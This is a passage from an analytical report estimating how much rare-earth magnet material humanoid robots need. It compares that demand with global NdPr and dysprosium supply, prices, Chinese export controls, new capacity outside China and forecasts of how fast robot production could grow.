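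The composition of the magnets is also a guess. Manufacturers grade NdFeB magnets by the temperature they can withstand. Alden assumes an even split between grade H (up to 120 °C) and grade SH (up to 150 °C), because the copper coils in one company's robot motors can reach 155 °C and the magnets stay cooler than the coils. Alden halves the US Department of Energy's dysprosium figures for these grades, 28 and 42 grams per kilogram, to allow for grain boundary diffusion, and replaces the missing dysprosium with NdPr. A kilogram of the average magnet then contains 17.5 grams of dysprosium and 282.5 grams of NdPr.

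| | Robot with 2 kg of magnets | Robot with 3.25 kg (midpoint) | Robot with 4.5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdPr | 0.57 kg | 0.92 kg | 1.3 kg |
| Dysprosium | 35 g | 57 g | 79 g |

If the magnets are rated one temperature grade higher or lower than assumed, the amount of heavy rare earths changes by up to 50%. The amount of neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) hardly changes, because moving one grade swaps only about seven grams of NdPr for heavy rare earths per kilogram of magnet. A robot plumber could well need the higher grade, since holding a crouch heats the leg motors. If manufacturers skipped the diffusion step, each robot would need twice as much dysprosium.

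The weight of magnets per robot may also rise. Humanoids so far have had 30 to 40 motors, and the research firm Adamas Intelligence expects the number to approach 78, its count of human joints (*What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand*). Optimus already has 78 actuators, but 50 of them are in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Finger motors are tiny, and Alden says hands account for only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so doubling the number of motors would take much less than twice the material. A robot on wheels would need less magnet material than one on legs, because it has no hips and knees to drive.

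### Ten million robots a year

The Bank of America Institute projects that companies will build 10 million humanoids a year by 2035. At 0.92 kilograms of NdPr each, they would need about 9 million kilograms a year, or roughly a tenth of the 87 million kilograms sold in 2024.

To add dysprosium and terbium together, Alden counts a kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kilograms of dysprosium. On this scale, the world sold 4.7 million kilograms of heavy rare earths in 2024, and 10 million robots would need 12% of that amount. The 1.4 million robots in Goldman Sachs' base case for 2035 would need 1.7%.

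Electric cars already use far more magnet material than robots. People bought 21 million of them in 2025, with an average of 1.4 kilograms of magnet in each. That is less than half of what a humanoid contains, but car motors run hotter, so heavy rare earths make up 4.25 to 5.5% of their magnets, compared with 1.75% in Alden's robot. The cars used about 1.47 million kilograms of heavy rare earths, enough for 26 million robots. If Alden's magnet grade is off by one step in either direction, that amount would be enough for between 17 million and 52 million robots.

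Argus Media cites a figure of over 60,000 tonnes for magnets in electric cars in 2025, twice Alden's. That figure may include the small motors that move windows and seats. By either estimate, the car industry uses far more magnets than the robot industry, which used less than 35 tonnes that year.

The comparison with cars shows that magnet makers have already expanded on this scale for one new product. But the cars still need those magnets, so the makers may not have enough to spare for 26 million robots. Demand for the four magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to grow by another third by 2030 under current policies (*Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*). A third of 2024's NdPr sales is 29 million kilograms, about what 30 million robots a year would use, and suppliers would have to provide that much more even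 if few robots were sold.

### Ten billion robots, and more modest forecasts

The most alarming estimate is based on Elon Musk's prediction that the world will have 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* calculates that building them would take 186 years of NdFeB magnet production at the current rate. To reach 10 billion by 2040, robot production would have to grow so fast that companies would build about half of the robots in 2040 alone, so magnet capacity would have to grow 93-fold.

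Alden's quantities give a lower total, though still about 106 years of NdPr sales. Ryan Castilloux, who runs Adamas Intelligence, more recently gave S&P Global (2026) a figure of "more than 100 times current global production".

Adamas Intelligence made the calculation to show that building 10 billion robots by 2040 is practically impossible, and said that it was not a forecast. Other writers have left out the assumption of 10 billion robots. For example, index.vn's *NdFeB magnets could become a bottleneck in mass production of humanoid robots* links the 186-fold increase to production of "hundreds of millions of robots per year". By Alden's method, 300 million robots a year would need about three times the NdPr sold in 2024. That would be very hard to supply, but it is about a sixtieth of what the article implies.

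In *Robotics remain the new frontier of medium- to long-term demand*, the firm forecasts tens of millions of robots a year by 2040 and expects them to overtake electric cars by then as the largest use of NdFeB magnets. The table applies Alden's midpoint figure for magnet material per robot to this and other forecasts, counting "tens of millions" as 30 million.

| Forecast | Robots a year | NdPr needed, compared with 2024 sales | Heavy rare earths needed, compared with 2024 sales |
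|---|---|---|---|
| Argus Media's market sources, 2030 | 890,000 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Goldman Sachs base case, 2035 | 1.4 million | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Bank of America Institute, 2035 | 10 million | 11% | 12% |
| Adamas Intelligence, 2040 | 30 million | 32% | 36% |
| CRU, 2040 | 100 million | 106% | 121% |
| Musk, average for the 2030s | nearly 1 billion | about 11 times | about 12 times |

Magnets are a minor problem in the first two rows and a serious one from about the fourth. Whether they hold robots back therefore depends mainly on how many robots people would otherwise buy, and the forecasts of that number for 2035 and 2040 differ by a factor of several hundred.

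CRU's forecast starts from the jobs that humanoids might do. Nikolic scored more than 830 American occupations on five criteria, including how repetitive the work is, how orderly the workplace is and how little harm a mistake does, and concluded that humanoids could replace 39% of them. Electricians who rewire old houses would presumably score badly on all three. Most of the 100 million robots would then do other work, and making them would use magnets that any robot electricians would also need.

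Morgan Stanley is among the more worried forecasters. Anand expects over a billion humanoids by 2050 and calls critical minerals their possible "Achilles' heel". In June 2025 he forecast a 26% deficit in the NdPr market by 2040. Such forecasts compare expected demand with the supply that companies have planned so far. A shortage would raise the price, leading some companies to mine more and others to use less, so the forecast doesn't mean that a quarter of buyers will go without. Anand's team used its research to recommend 34 shares to investors, so it had a reason to make the demand sound large.

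Some analysts worry about an oversupply of magnets instead. Gibson (2026), in *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply*, reports that the research firm IDTechEx expects demand for rare-earth magnets to grow only 1.5-fold in ten years, even with humanoids included, and magnet factories to run at 59% of capacity in 2037. IDTechEx and Morgan Stanley could both be right, since the world could have too many magnet factories and too little NdPr to supply them. The commentary in the journal *Chem Circularity* that Nandi summarises falls between the two. It calculates that a million humanoids a year would need about 1,000 tonnes of NdPr, close to Alden's figure, and describes the risks as largely manageable if manufacturers and governments act soon.

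### A robot for every American electrician and plumber

Almost all of these forecasts cover robots in general, and electrical work and plumbing are a much smaller market. The United States has about 1.3 million jobs in these trades, including roughly half a million for plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters. Building one robot for each job, at 0.92 kilograms of NdPr per robot, would take 1.2 million kilograms, or 1.4% of the NdPr sold worldwide in 2024. The robots' dysprosium would be about 1.6% of that year's heavy rare earths. Their magnets would weigh around 4,300 tonnes, as much as electric cars use in seven or eight weeks.

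This is the amount for the whole fleet, not for each year. If the robots last seven years, as Nikolic assumes, replacing the worn-out ones would take 0.2% of annual NdPr sales.

One robot per worker may be too few, because robots are still much slower than people at most manual work. But even five robots per worker would need only 7% of one year's NdPr sales. The answer also doesn't change much if other countries do the same. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If every country had as many electricians and plumbers per head, replacing them all with one robot each would take about a third of one year's NdPr sales, or 3% a year over a decade.

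The amount is larger relative to American consumption. Nandi equates 1,000 tonnes with about 20% of the NdPr the United States now uses in a year, so robots for the trades would need about a quarter of a year's American use. Supplying that from domestic sources alone would be awkward but feasible over several years.

A shortage would therefore protect electricians and plumbers only if other buyers outbid the companies that make robots for their trades. Those companies could afford to bid high. The IEA's full report, *Rare earth elements*, puts the world market for magnet rare earths at about $6.4 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of what American electricians' work costs at $30 an hour. A contractor who expects to gain $10,000 more from a robot than it costs could pay $3,000 extra for every kilogram of magnet in it and still profit.

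Car makers would probably be the first to buy fewer magnets, because the alternatives work better in cars than in robots. Warehouses and factories might compete more strongly for the supply. A warehouse robot can work 20 hours a day, while a robot electrician would spend part of the day travelling and waiting to be let into buildings. High wages make each hour of a robot electrician's work valuable, but a contractor might get far fewer hours from it. For this reason, if magnets were very scarce, repair work in old houses might get robots last, even though the trade as a whole could afford them.

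### What expensive magnets would add to a robot's price

If magnets cost $100 a kilogram and a robot contains three kilograms, its magnets cost $300. A tenfold rise in magnet prices would add $2,700, or 13.5%, to the price of a $20,000 robot. That would rarely change a buyer's decision to replace a worker who earns $60,000 a year.

The $100 figure is now too low outside China. It can be checked against the prices of the raw materials, which suppliers sell as oxides. At Alden's midpoint, a robot needs about 1.06 kilograms of NdPr oxide and 65 grams of dysprosium oxide.

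| | In China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| NdPr oxide, per kg | about $100 | $110 |
| Dysprosium oxide, per kg | about $220 | $4,875 |
| NdPr in one robot | $106 | $117 |
| Dysprosium in one robot | $14 | $317 |
| Both | about $120 | about $435 |

The Chinese NdPr price is from early June 2026 (Shanghai Metals Market's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026)), converted at seven yuan to the dollar. The $110 is the minimum price the US government guarantees the mining company MP Materials. The dysprosium price is from 17 November, when dysprosium cost nearly 22 times as much in Europe as in China because of export controls, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

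At these prices, a manufacturer outside China pays about $134 for the rare earths in each kilogram of magnet, not counting manufacturing costs or material lost in cutting. A tenfold rise in these prices would add about $3,900 to the cost of the robot, or nearly 20% of $20,000. In China it would add about $1,100.

The price of dysprosium has already risen sharply in Europe. Dysprosium makes up under 2% of the magnet in Alden's robot but, at European prices, almost three quarters of the cost of its rare earths. Researchers at Leiden University also found that dysprosium accounts for a surprisingly large share of a magnet's cost (Universiteit Leiden (2026)). Yet a 22-fold difference in its price adds only about $300 to the cost of a robot. The price of NdPr roughly doubled between July 2025 and February 2026, from about $60 to $120 a kilogram, according to an adviser quoted by S&P Global. That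 increase added about $64 per robot.

Manufacturers can soften the effect a little by switching between terbium and dysprosium, the two heavy rare earths that help magnets withstand heat. Terbium is 2.5 times as effective, but in China it costs over four times as much, so dysprosium is the cheaper choice. In Europe terbium has become the cheaper choice, because its November price of $10,500 was just over twice that of dysprosium.

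A tenfold rise in every price is also an extreme case. Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare-earth magnet prices* (2026) forecasts gradual growth through 2035. The $20,000 figure is the industry's long-term target for the cost of a robot's parts. McKinsey puts that cost at $30,000 to $150,000 today, and $435 is at most 1.5% of it.

None of this helps a company that can't get magnets at all. Musk has said that a lack of magnets affected production of Optimus, and he could have afforded to pay more. A government can stop a factory by refusing an export licence for a few hundred dollars' worth of material. That risk depends much more on who supplies the magnets than on how much magnet material a robot contains.

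### Motors with fewer rare earths, or none

Robot makers have several ways to use less NdFeB, and each makes the robot worse in some respect.

Ferrite motors need no rare earths but are about 30% heavier, so a 500-gram elbow motor would weigh 650 grams. Extra weight does the most harm far from the body. index.vn cites figures from Firgelli, an actuator maker, showing that a change of 200 grams at the ankle can carry a penalty of up to 1.3 kilograms, and concludes that replacing NdFeB in robot joints is impractical. Alden thinks ferrite motors would probably work for most joints. This seems more plausible for the hips and shoulders, which have the largest motors and where extra weight does the least harm.

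Some motors have no permanent magnets. In an induction motor, for instance, the changing field of the fixed coils produces currents in the rotor, which make it magnetic. Several electric cars already have magnet-free motors. They suit robots less well, because a robot often has to hold still under load, for example while pressing a water heater against a wall. Any motor needs current to hold up a weight, but a magnet-free one needs additional current to maintain its field, so it gets hotter and drains the battery faster. Adamas Intelligence notes that these motors also need more copper.

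Magnet-free car motors could help robots indirectly. If one in seven electric cars that now have magnet motors switched to magnet-free ones, the magnets saved in a year would be enough for one robot per American electrician and plumber.

Robot makers can also use more gearing and smaller motors, which need smaller magnets. Alden attributes the spread in magnet estimates largely to this choice. Western humanoids mostly have high-ratio harmonic drives and are near the lower end, at 2 kilograms, while Chinese ones tend to have large motors with little gearing and are nearer 4.5. More gearing could therefore reduce the magnet material by over half. However, the gearboxes are expensive and may also be in short supply. Highly geared joints also respond more slowly to force, so saving magnets this way could make a robot clumsier.

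Using less dysprosium per magnet is easier, but Alden's estimate already includes the 50% saving from grain boundary diffusion. Better cooling could save more, because a magnet rated for 120 °C needs a third less dysprosium than one rated for 150 °C. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers worked together to use less, and Japan's total rare-earth demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. That total includes rare earths for other uses, such as glass polishing, so magnet makers may not be able to save as much.

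Iron nitride is the least proven option. Iron and nitrogen are cheap and plentiful, and in theory the compound could make a very strong magnet, but researchers have struggled to turn it into solid magnets that keep their strength against the opposing magnetic fields inside a motor. S&P Global reports that two Japanese manufacturers, Proterial and Aichi Steel, are also developing and selling magnets without rare earths. A robot maker that wants to use less NdFeB in the next few years will more likely have to rely on ferrite magnets and gears.

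### Why hands are the hardest place to substitute

In a robot's hand, the extra size of ferrite motors is a bigger problem than their extra weight. If the motors in a hand weigh 300 grams, switching to ferrite would add 90 grams, which the shoulder could manage. But a hand that has to reach a nut behind a basin can't be much thicker than a person's. Magnet-free motors are unsuitable because gripping a tool means holding a position, often for minutes, and a tiny motor gets rid of heat poorly. Higher gear ratios would make the fingers worse at responding to force, which hands need to do more than any other part of the robot.

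Robot makers can put the motors in the forearm, where there is more room, and pull the fingers with tendons. They can also use a simpler hand. Boston Dynamics' Atlas has three-fingered grippers with seven actuators each, or 14 in total, compared with 50 in the hands of Optimus (Adamas Intelligence). Agility Robotics prefers arms that switch between specialised tools and considers many five-fingered hands "not that useful" in industry. But Adamas Intelligence warns in *Will the future of humanoid robots be hands on or hands off?* that a robot with a full set of motorised tools could need more magnets than one with a pair of hands. Some mixture of hands and tools seems likely for an electrician's work, where the next job might need a cable cutter, a screwdriver or just two fingers in a narrow gap.

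Robots for the trades therefore depend on NdFeB more than robots that only carry boxes do, but they need very little of it. A company short of magnets could keep NdFeB for the hands and fit ferrite motors everywhere else. If the hands contain 10% of a robot's magnets, building 10 million such robots a year would take about 1% of the NdPr sold in 2024 instead of 10%.

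## Who supplies magnet materials, and how fast supply can grow

Robots that do the work of electricians and plumbers would need only a small share of the world's magnets, but China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets in 2024, according to the IEA. Manufacturers make sintered magnets, the strongest kind, by pressing metal powder into shape and heating it until the grains fuse. New mines elsewhere would not be enough to end this dependence on China, because turning ore into magnets takes several difficult steps.

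### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but few places have enough of them to be worth mining. Most neodymium and praseodymium come from hard rock, which miners crush and treat with chemicals to get a mixture of rare-earth compounds. Much of the dysprosium and terbium comes from soft clays in southern China and Myanmar. Miners there often pump a solution such as ammonium sulphate into the ground and collect the liquid that carries the metals out. This method is cheap and needs no crushing, but it can contaminate groundwater.

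Refiners then separate the elements, which are chemically very similar. They mix the dissolved rare earths with a solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeat this in a long series of tanks until each element is nearly pure. The IEA reports that separating heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating light ones. The product is an oxide, usually a powder.

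Another plant turns the oxide into metal, typically by passing a current through molten salt. Manufacturers melt the metal with iron and boron, cast the alloy into flakes and mill them into fine powder. They press the powder in a magnetic field so the grains line up, then sinter it into a solid block, which they cut to size, coat against corrosion and magnetise.

| Stage | China's share of world output | Year |
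|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% | 2025 |
| Mining, the four magnet rare earths | 60% | 2024 |
| Refining the magnet rare earths | 91% | 2024 |
| Making sintered magnets | 94% | 2024 |
| Making bonded magnets (powder set in plastic) | 80% | 2024 |

The first figure comes from the US Geological Survey's annual summary, *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), and the others come from the IEA. Few companies outside China can turn oxide into metal, a step the IEA calls a critical bottleneck.

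Press reports often confuse these stages. The Next Web, for instance, writes that China refines roughly 90% of the rare-earth magnets in humanoids, but refineries produce oxides, which other plants, often in different countries, make into magnets. A robot maker can't use the oxide powder from a new refinery in Malaysia until someone turns it into magnets.

China's lead in magnets is fairly recent. In 2005 it made about half of the world's sintered magnets and Japan made nearly all the rest, but by 2024 Japan's share had fallen to about 5%. China's refiners rely on Myanmar for heavy rare earths. In 2024 Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, largely in informal mines in Kachin State. Local conflicts over who governs the area closed the border with China at the end of that year, and it reopened only gradually.

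### What China's export rules cover

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers their compounds and metals, and magnets that contain them. Exporters generally have to apply case by case, although China began giving some of them general licences later that year, according to Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*.

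Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so refined NdPr can leave China freely, as Alden points out. A robot's magnets usually can't, because they contain a little dysprosium. Many magnet makers tried to avoid the rule by switching to holmium, another heavy rare earth.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider rules. They added holmium and four more elements to the list, as well as equipment for milling, separating and refining. They would also have required a licence to sell parts made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology, even within a single foreign country. A German company could have needed a Chinese licence to sell a motor containing a Chinese magnet to a German robot factory.

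China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, just before the suspension ran out, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension covers six notices from 2025, some of which deal with batteries and very hard industrial materials (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026).

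The April rules remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirmed on 1 December. In October a spokesman for China's commerce ministry offered to keep helping European buyers get licences, in return for help with Chinese companies' cases in Europe (Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026)). On 24 November China announced that it was extending a separate suspension, of export restrictions on US-bound materials such as gallium and germanium, to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

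China can also aim its controls at one country. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, a category that includes rare earths. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that Japan's imports of raw materials for dysprosium fell 82% in the first half of the year. Japan is the second-largest magnet maker, so such a restriction also reduces the supply of magnets from outside China.

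### Why a higher bid may not help

Musk told investors in April 2025 that the new licence rule had affected production of Optimus. He said Tesla was trying to get a licence, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets would not be put to military use. Tesla was then building only small numbers of robots, so the rule delayed development, but the delay is little evidence of how the rule would affect mass production.

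The effect on carmakers was larger. China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some car factories in Europe, the United States and elsewhere cut production or closed for a time. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Carmakers would gladly have paid that to keep their factories open, but exporters without a licence could not ship magnets at any price.

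Companies that make robots for well-paid trades could outbid other magnet buyers in an ordinary shortage, but an export licence depends on who the buyer is, what the magnets are for and relations between the two governments. A robot maker with a military customer might have more trouble getting a licence than one that sells only to plumbers, whatever price either offers.

Money can still help indirectly. The April rules cover materials and magnets, so a company abroad may be able to import a finished Chinese motor with the magnet inside. If China brought back the October rules, they would block this too, because they also cover parts and assemblies. A company can also pay extra for a magnet from Japan or the United States, but few are for sale, and their makers may also need Chinese dysprosium.

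Stockpiling is another possibility, because the amounts are small by world standards. One robot for every American electrician and plumber would take about 85 tonnes of dysprosium oxide, which would cost about $19 million at Chinese prices, or $410 million at the price in Europe in mid-November. But 85 tonnes would be a large order for an American importer, and China would have to license the sale. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, not counting what arrived inside magnets and finished goods (Johnston).

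The price gap between Europe and China also widened during 2026. The IEA reported in the middle of the year that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. By November, dysprosium cost 22 times as much. Buyers may have been stocking up in case the suspension lapsed, or licences may have become harder to get.

### Mines, refineries and magnet plants outside China

Companies outside China refine about 7.8 million kilograms of NdPr a year, according to Alden's calculation from the accounts of the two main producers, Lynas of Australia and MP Materials of the United States. That would be enough for over eight million robots if nobody else wanted it. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16 million kilograms, twice as much as refineries outside China can handle, so more mines alone would not give robot makers more NdPr.

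Refining has begun to catch up. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals doubled to 8,900 tonnes in 2025, while exports of ores and compounds fell from 37,500 tonnes to 14,000 (Johnston). As production also rose in Malaysia, rare earths were the main exception in a year when refining of most critical minerals became more concentrated.

The table shows what three companies plan to add. The Lynas and MP Materials figures are the IEA's estimates of extra output by 2035, in tonnes a year. For mining and refining, these estimates cover all rare earths, not only NdPr.

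| Company | Mining | Refining | Magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas | 21,300 (Australia) | 17,200 (Malaysia) and 4,000 (Texas) | None listed |
| MP Materials | 11,000 (California) | 5,250 (California) | 7,000 (two US plants) |
| Serra Verde | Total of 6,400 by the end of 2027 (Brazil) | None listed | None listed |

Serra Verde is the smallest of these but may matter most for robots, because its clays are rich in dysprosium and terbium. Alden calls it the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia. If 1% of its planned output were dysprosium oxide, that would be enough for nearly a million robots a year. A refiner would still have to separate the dysprosium. In 2025 no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities, although at least five were building the capacity to do so. MP Materials has a $150 million government loan for a plant to separate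 them, and Lynas plans one in Malaysia.

Magnet making is the stage of supply furthest behind outside China. MP Materials in Texas and Neo Performance Materials in Estonia both opened magnet plants in 2025, and companies have announced about 14 entirely new projects outside China. By 2035, all the existing and planned plants outside China could make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets and magnet alloy a year. China exported 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2025, so these plants would at best replace what other countries already buy from China. The IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half over the same period, mostly because of electric cars.

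The 7,000 tonnes a year from MP Materials' two plants is more than the 4,300 tonnes in a fleet of one robot per American electrician and plumber. But robot makers would have to compete with carmakers and arms manufacturers for a share of it.

### Building times and delays

New mines take about eight years on average from announcement to production, according to the IEA. Magnet plants can be quicker. MP Materials began building its first in 2022 and was making magnets in 2025. But magnet plants need rare-earth metal, and many of the announced projects do not yet cover every step from oxide to finished magnet.

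Chinese suppliers make most of the specialised machinery, and buyers elsewhere may wait several years for it. In 2023 China also banned the export of technology for processing and refining rare earths (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Only one company outside China sells machines for grain boundary diffusion, a process that reduces the amount of dysprosium a magnet needs. Its machines reportedly cost more than ten times the Chinese price, and many of the methods are patented (IEA). Without these machines, a new American plant may need twice as much dysprosium, the metal China controls most tightly.

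Workers with the right experience are also scarce outside China. Separation plants need people who can keep hundreds of linked tanks in balance, and magnet makers need people who have spent years adjusting powders and furnaces. Buyers add further delay because they test a new supplier's magnets at length before they commit to an order, and the supplier needs that order to raise the money for the plant.

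### Price floors and guaranteed buyers

Investors have good reason to hesitate because prices are volatile. After China restricted exports in 2010, some prices rose as much as tenfold, then fell back. NdPr oxide averaged $124 a kilogram in 2022 and $55 in 2024, according to Johnston. A company that began planning a mine at the 2022 price would have seen its expected income fall by more than half long before it could sell anything. The price rose to an average of $69 in 2025 and much further early in 2026.

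Miners also can't produce only the valuable elements. Cerium and lanthanum make up almost half of the rare earths sold by weight, but their oxides cost less than $2 a kilogram in 2025. A large rise in demand for robots would leave mines with even more of both to sell.

Governments now carry some of this risk. The US government has bought 15% of MP Materials (Industrial Info Resources) and guarantees the company $110 for each kilogram of NdPr, twice the average price in 2024. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. It has also guaranteed buyers for everything the company's second magnet plant makes for ten years. Serra Verde has a $565 million US government finance package, which gives the government the option to take a stake.

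A price guarantee is an expensive way to attract investors. The IEA estimates that price support for a typical refinery outside China raises its rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and costs about $18 million a year. An upfront cash grant raises the return by 1.3 points and costs $3.5 million a year, so each extra point costs nearly three times as much with price support. But a grant would not protect a refinery from a long slump in prices, which China, with 91% of the market, could cause by selling more.

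Japan has worked the longest to secure its own supply of rare earths. A government-backed investment vehicle put about A$200 million into Lynas to secure Australian ore, which Lynas refines in Malaysia for Japanese manufacturers. Japan still had trouble getting dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, this year, so having one successful supplier of light rare earths did not make it independent.

The European Union aims to get no more than 65% of each strategic raw material from any one outside country by 2030. It is unlikely to meet this target for magnets. The Next Web reports that Europe has almost no refining capacity, and the largest magnet expansion the IEA lists there, in Estonia, would add 2,800 tonnes a year by 2035. From 2028 the EU will require a label and a digital record for magnets above 200 grams, including those in industrial robots. This should make recycling easier, but few humanoids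 will be old enough to scrap by then.

Governments in advanced economies promised about $65 billion for critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but have paid out much less (IEA). The IEA thinks magnet rare earths alone need about $60 billion of public and private investment over ten years. Global Rift cites a more optimistic Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that NdPr output outside China will grow 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030, which would still leave a 36% shortfall.

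### How long the shortages could last

Known reserves of rare earths exceed 85 million tonnes, enough for more than 200 years at the 2025 rate of mining, and about half are outside China. Geology limits the supply of dysprosium and terbium more, since few deposits contain much of either, although suitable clays also exist in Brazil, Malaysia, Laos and Madagascar. Nobody has reliable figures for Myanmar's reserves. A worldwide shortage would have raised prices in China too, but dysprosium oxide there now costs little more than half the 2021 average price of $410 a kilogram (Johnston).

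The shortage of refineries and magnet plants outside China will probably last until at least the mid-2030s. A mine announced today would open in about 2034, and the IEA expects capacity outside China to fall short of demand even in 2035. Robot makers could secure supply from outside China sooner than carmakers, because they need much less and could sign contracts for a large part of one new plant's output. Another fall in rare-earth prices like the one after 2022 could delay both.

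Political shortages can start and end much faster. Exports recovered within months in 2025, and China dropped its 2010 restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The October rules could return on 10 January or stay suspended for years. China has a reason to hold back, because each refused licence encourages other countries to build their own plants, but it can still refuse licences at any time until those plants are running.

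Refusing export licences for magnets would not limit robots made in China, which already has the magnets. If a Chinese company built the first good robot electrician, American contractors could import it unless either government blocked the sale. For robots made elsewhere, the effect would depend heavily on when dexterity improves. If robots can work in old houses by 2029, a refused licence could keep them scarce for several years. If that takes until the late 2030s, many of the magnet plants now planned should already be open.

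## How fast robot fleets could grow

Even with enough magnets, robot makers couldn't replace many electricians soon, because they still build very few robots. Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). The market research firm Interact Analysis puts the figure at over 20,000, ten times as many as in 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). Only about a tenth of those went into real work, and most of these projects were small trials that depended on subsidies or investors.

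### Output in 2026

Production has grown quickly this year. Counterpoint Research (2026), another market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. It counted over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025.

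Other counts for the first half differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one count of 19,100 robots worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a still higher figure from a Chinese industry committee. Analysts may disagree about what counts as a humanoid or whether to include robots that makers keep for their own use.

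Few of these robots do a manual worker's job. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

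Humanoids in Chinese factories are about half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. In one of the best-documented jobs, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a robot from Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 working hours, or about 72 an hour (Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). The robot took eleven months to work those hours, which a full-time employee would work in about seven.

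### Tesla's late start

Tesla has the most ambitious production plans and a poor record of meeting them. In January 2025 Elon Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Electrek reports that a year later he admitted none were doing useful work. In July 2026 Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed its Optimus lines in California and Texas as under construction. According to a transcript on AllMind, Musk told investors that the robot had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. He expected output to stay low for a long time before it rose.

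Tesla has since begun production. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Musk announced "early production" on 21 October. By then, Tesla had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, though Musk thought it would take a year or longer to reach that rate. At full speed, the line would make about 18 times as many humanoids a year as the world will probably make in 2026.

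Tesla has not published how many Optimus robots it has built. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, explains that each robot has about 10,000 parts, so the part in shortest supply limits how fast Tesla can build them. Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of the first robots to practise tasks and produce training data. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, other companies will have to wait until late 2027 for deliveries because Tesla still has problems with the hands, durability and AI.

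Chinese makers have increased output much faster. AgiBot, the largest, had made 10,000 humanoids by the end of March 2026 and 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Many of its robots are small models for shows and research, which are probably easier to build than robots that can work a full shift.

### Growth trends and wartime production

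Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They start with current trends. Humanoid output doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate companies would make about 75 million in 2031. They don't trust this projection, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of four-legged robots, which have practical uses such as inspecting industrial sites, doubled every ten months. Output of industrial arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

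They then look at what happened when wars suddenly increased demand for complicated goods. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column is the later growth factor divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
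| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière consider an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant range, which excludes rubber and drones. Rubber may deserve more weight because that industry, like robotics, started from almost nothing. Even with government money and wartime urgency, it took four years to build.

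Denain and Rivière apply the range to a scenario in which the leap in ability comes at the end of 2027. By then, companies might be making 200,000 humanoids a year, with output doubling every nine months, or growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. An acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would be about 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

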